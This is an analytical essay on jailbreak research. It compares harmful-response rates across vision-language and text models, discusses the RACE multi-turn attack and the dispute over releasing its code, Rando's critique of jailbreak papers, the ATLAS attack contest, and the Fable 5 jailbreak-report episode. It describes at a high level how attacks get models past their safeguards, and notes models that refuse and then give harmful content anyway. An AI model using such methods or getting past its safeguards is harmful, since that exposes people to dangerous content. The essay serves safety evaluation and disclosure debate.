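The SafeBench paper contains the group's broadest comparison. Ying and colleagues gave 21 vision-language models harmful requests with matching pictures, without using a jailbreak, and measured how often the models gave harmful responses. The rates for the six commercial models ranged from 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.4% for GPT-4o. The 15 open models averaged 28.3%, ranging from 1.2% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Vision to 55.1% for Qwen2-VL-2B. (In the text, ShareGPT4V is described as the worst open model, at 38.8%, but three models have higher rates in the results table.) Phi-3-Vision's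 rate was lower than GPT-4o's, which is a reason not to treat open models as one group.

On a smaller version of the test, the five-model jury that scored the replies agreed well with five volunteers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Discussion also brought the jurors closer to the final verdict, raising their average kappa from 0.37 to 0.61. This increase is weaker evidence that the verdicts were right, because discussion can also lead jurors to agree on a wrong verdict.

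Ying and colleagues then ran three existing attacks on three of the open models. Without an attack, Qwen-VL-Chat had looked much safer than the other two, with a rate of 10.4% compared with 30.5% and 35.2%. Under attack, all three averaged between 55% and 57%. As with V3, good results on plain requests did not predict resistance to jailbreaks.

### Newer comparisons

These models are now old, but researchers still use some of them as reference points. For example, *aiXamine* (2026) tests GPT-4o alongside GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1.

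R1 still did badly on some tests in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports scores from a Stanford University evaluation, where 1 is the best possible score. R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench, one of the evaluation's five tests, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5. R1 scored at least 0.95 on the other four, which raised its average to 0.87. On a second Stanford evaluation, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), R1 averaged 0.48, compared with 0.79 for Alibaba's Qwen3. Grok-4, from the American company xAI, scored lower than R1 on both HarmBench and the second evaluation, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese developers.

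In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, which also covers Qwen3-VL and Grok 4.1 Fast, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the MM-SafetyBench image attack. It succeeded in 5.2% of attempts against GPT-5.2, compared with an average of about 50% against GPT-4o across all 13 categories in the 2024 study. Much of that difference probably comes from the scoring. GPT-4o's average drops to 19.7% without the five categories on advice and politics, and Ma and colleagues used a different judge, a classifier called Qwen3Guard. Resistance to this attack has probably improved, but it is hard to tell by how much.

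Text attacks remained a serious problem. Ma and colleagues applied 30 attacks to each of 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 on just 6 of the requests, Grok 4.1 Fast on 4, Gemini 3 Pro on 2 and Qwen3-VL on none. This measure is deliberately harsh, since a model fails a request if even one attack succeeds. GPT-5.2 averaged 97.2% safe replies under image attacks, but this doesn't show that images are now the safer channel, because the image tests used ready-made prompts and excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

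Again, the models' ranking on standard tests did not hold under attack. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the fewest safe replies on standard text tests, 66.6% compared with 88.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but did slightly better than Gemini under text attacks, with 46.4% compared with 41.2%.

The judge, Qwen3Guard, may also be unreliable here. Under text attacks, it classed 80.8% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have counted at least 26% as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues give examples of models refusing at first and then providing the harmful content anyway. It is doubtful that this happened in more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's replies, given how ChatGPT seems to have treated refusals in the 2024 study.

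Fixed templates had limited success in these tests, much as they had against GPT-4o in 2024. Only attacks that adapted over several turns of conversation kept working on all the models.

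## The dispute over publishing jailbreaks

RACE, the group's multi-turn attack, poses a harmful request as a set of reasoning problems. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported attack success rates of 82% against OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 92% against DeepSeek's R1 in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*. They released the attack's code with the paper in February 2025, as Ying and colleagues had done with BAP the year before.

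The two rates come from a sample of 50 AdvBench requests, so they represent 41 and 46 successes, as judged by a language model. The o1 result is more surprising because OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about its safety policies before answering, and the older attacks in the study did worse against o1 than against GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Ying and colleagues also tried four existing defences on six other models. The best, which prompts the model to check its output for safety, cut RACE's success rate by an average of 17.6 percentage points (the paper's results table gives 18.2). With that defence, RACE still succeeded on 71% of the AdvBench sample and about half of HarmBench. All four defences come from work on single-turn attacks, so a defence made for conversations might do better.

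### The case for open release

In the RACE paper, Ying and colleagues acknowledge that attackers and defenders can both use their research. They argue for publishing it because current safety training may not stop multi-turn attacks, and developers can use the findings to improve that training. They say that they oppose malicious use and have left out explicitly harmful outputs. Leaving these out does little to hold back an attacker, who can run the code to get such outputs. In the main text, they don't mention warning OpenAI, DeepSeek or any other developer before release.

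People in software security have long argued for publishing flaws. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, summarizes the argument as the view that published reports help the people who fix software more than the people who attack it. But they are arguing for responsible disclosure, in which the finder normally tells the software's maker first and allows time for a fix.

It also assumes that a fix is possible. A software maker can usually correct faulty code, but Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer can also only fix the copies it controls. The weights of R1 and three smaller models in the RACE tests are public, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version.

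### Rando's case against most jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the AI security researcher Javier Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers teach the field very little, because researchers already know that refusals can fail when someone manipulates the input. This objection has little to do with danger. Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed to raise a score. According to Rando, the typical paper makes a small change to a known attack and reports a success rate 5% higher.

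Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. After the first famous paper on exploiting them, researchers did not write hundreds more about similar attacks. The important work found fundamentally new ways to exploit them or defend against them. By the same logic, a jailbreak paper is worth writing if it breaks a model or defence that is supposed to be robust, or if it studies a new kind of system. A paper that only offers another fictional scenario, or a small change that gets an old attack past the latest patch, doesn't qualify.

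A later version on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with a machine-learning conference, includes three replies that Rando had collected:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own impact, so reviewers should help. Rando agrees, but still wants researchers to think about impact before they start.
- Incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems.
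- Systems are becoming harder to jailbreak in practice. Rando accepts this too, but attributes most of the progress to closed commercial systems with many components. People have still broken all of them in some way, and their secrecy makes it harder to tell whether anyone understands the underlying problem better.

### How much RACE adds

RACE gives both sides of this argument some support. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 47 of the 50 AdvBench requests, while the best earlier attack, an automated one called TAP, succeeded on 44. A difference of three requests could easily be due to chance. HarmBench, with 400 requests, is a better test:

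| HarmBench | No attack | TAP | RACE | RACE's lead over TAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 13.8% | 55.0% | 55.3% | 0.3 |
| Qwen | 14.8% | 55.8% | 56.3% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 59.5% | 82.8% | 23.3 |
| GLM | 24.0% | 62.5% | 88.0% | 25.5 |

The leads on Gemma and Qwen are one and two requests out of 400, smaller than even the small gains Rando complains about. The other four leads are too large to be chance. On GLM, PAIR did better than TAP, at 67.5%, so RACE's lead over the best earlier attack was 20.5 points. The gap of up to 62.3 points that Ying and colleagues highlight is between RACE and the weakest of its four rivals on GPT-4o.

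TAP isn't really a conversational attack, since it keeps rewriting a single message. RACE beat Chain of Attack, the most clearly conversational of its rivals, by 6.5 to 60 points on HarmBench. The o1 result also counts in RACE's favour, because o1 was a new kind of model whose developer had trained it to resist jailbreaks, the sort of target Rando recommends.

The paper is weaker on why RACE works, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the models' reasoning ability. They compared four kinds of reasoning task but did not test a similar conversation without one, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributes. Their other evidence is that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, gave harmful replies to 20% of plain requests, compared with 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But these two models, like R1 and V3, differ in more than their reasoning. Wei and colleagues' study of image jailbreaks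 comes closer to the kind of understanding Rando wants, because it tested a cause by altering a model's internal representations.

### What attackers and defenders gain

A paper can be useful to attackers even if researchers learn little from it. RACE needs only ordinary access to a chatbot, and someone with the code doesn't need to work out the method. But its attack success rate doesn't show whether the replies gave the attacker anything they couldn't have found with a search engine. Ying and colleagues added a score for how harmful the replies were, which rose as conversations got longer, but this score also came from a language model rating the text. The danger of releasing RACE is therefore largely unknown.

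Publication can also make an attack less effective, as probably happened to the widely circulated templates that failed against GPT-4o. Multi-turn attacks seem to last longer. Ma and colleagues found that attacks of this general kind still worked on every model they tested in 2026, about a year after RACE came out.

The main benefit of publication for defenders is a test they can run themselves, either to try the attack on a newer model or to measure a new defence against it. Published results are also easier to check. Chen and colleagues' rerun of BAP supported its basic effect but not its superiority over other attacks, and readers of the RACE paper can see that RACE's lead on Gemma is a single request.

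These benefits don't require immediate release to everyone, though. Ying and colleagues could have published the results and given the code to other researchers on request, or waited until developers had time to respond. That would have slowed independent checking, and it wouldn't have stopped a skilled attacker from rebuilding the method from the paper.

### A contest with rules

The group has also helped run a public contest, the ATLAS Challenge 2025, which Ying, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pushing the Limits of Safety*. In the first phase, 86 teams registered to attack two open vision-language models, with full access to the models' internals. The organisers chose 180 harmful requests from Beihang SafeBench, and teams submitted an image and a text for each. The top 20 teams qualified for a second phase, which added harder categories of request and a third model whose internals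 they could not see.

A language model judged the replies. A reply counted only if it was harmful and on the subject of the original request. This rule should exclude the off-topic replies that Chen and colleagues found with BAP. The top three teams won $1,200, $800 and $500.

The average listed score fell from 75.3 in the first phase to 61.2 in the second. The first-phase winner dropped from 96.95 to 66.22 and finished ninth, while the eventual winner rose from 66.67 to 93.56. If the second-phase scores are plain averages over the three models, a team that always succeeded on the two open models and never on the third would have scored 66.7. The winner must then have succeeded on at least 80% of requests against the third model, and five other teams on more than 42%. So several teams could jailbreak a model without seeing inside it, although the averages don't show how well most of the others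 did against it.

The ATLAS organisers wanted to encourage better defences as well as better attacks, but they scored only the attacks. This makes ATLAS very close to the contest for scores that Rando criticises. Its rules also did little to control what happened to the attacks afterwards, and the organisers openly released the code and data and described leading teams' strategies in their report. Organisers could instead give the results to the developers first.

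### Private reports and the Fable 5 episode

Private testing can involve far more work than an academic paper. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), government bodies, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its release on 9 June 2026. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's cyberattack abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

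Fable 5 nevertheless went offline within days because of a private report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) recounts that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials on 11 June that its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials. The next day, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

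*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, names Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy among those who raised concerns. It also quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher, who called the order "not well thought-out" because it applied even to Anthropic's Canadian and British employees.

The two sides described the danger very differently. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials describe a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, and accuse Anthropic of dismissing their concerns. A source close to the company denies this and says the company got no details in the first call, only 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

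Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The test results and her assessment support Anthropic's account, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had given Moussouris the report. Outsiders can't check this evidence as they could check a published paper.

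The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Miller (2026) also reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

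Public claims can be just as hard to settle. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a separate case in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Developers and governments had no agreed way to measure how serious such a finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale combines four scores:

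- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as merely informational, whatever the other scores are. A public technique gets the full score for ease of access, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. By this standard, releasing an attack's code makes the attack more serious, but only if it gives people something they couldn't already get.

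If developers use the scale to decide what to fix first, a researcher who keeps a jailbreak confidential may wait longer for a fix than one who publishes it. Moussouris also writes that "security through obscurity is still not the answer", but is directly criticizing guardrails that stop defenders from using AI, not researchers who withhold attacks.

Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. This gives researchers a clear place to report a problem with one model. RACE is harder to report this way because Ying and colleagues tested it on nine models from five developers, and some of those models were already on other people's computers.
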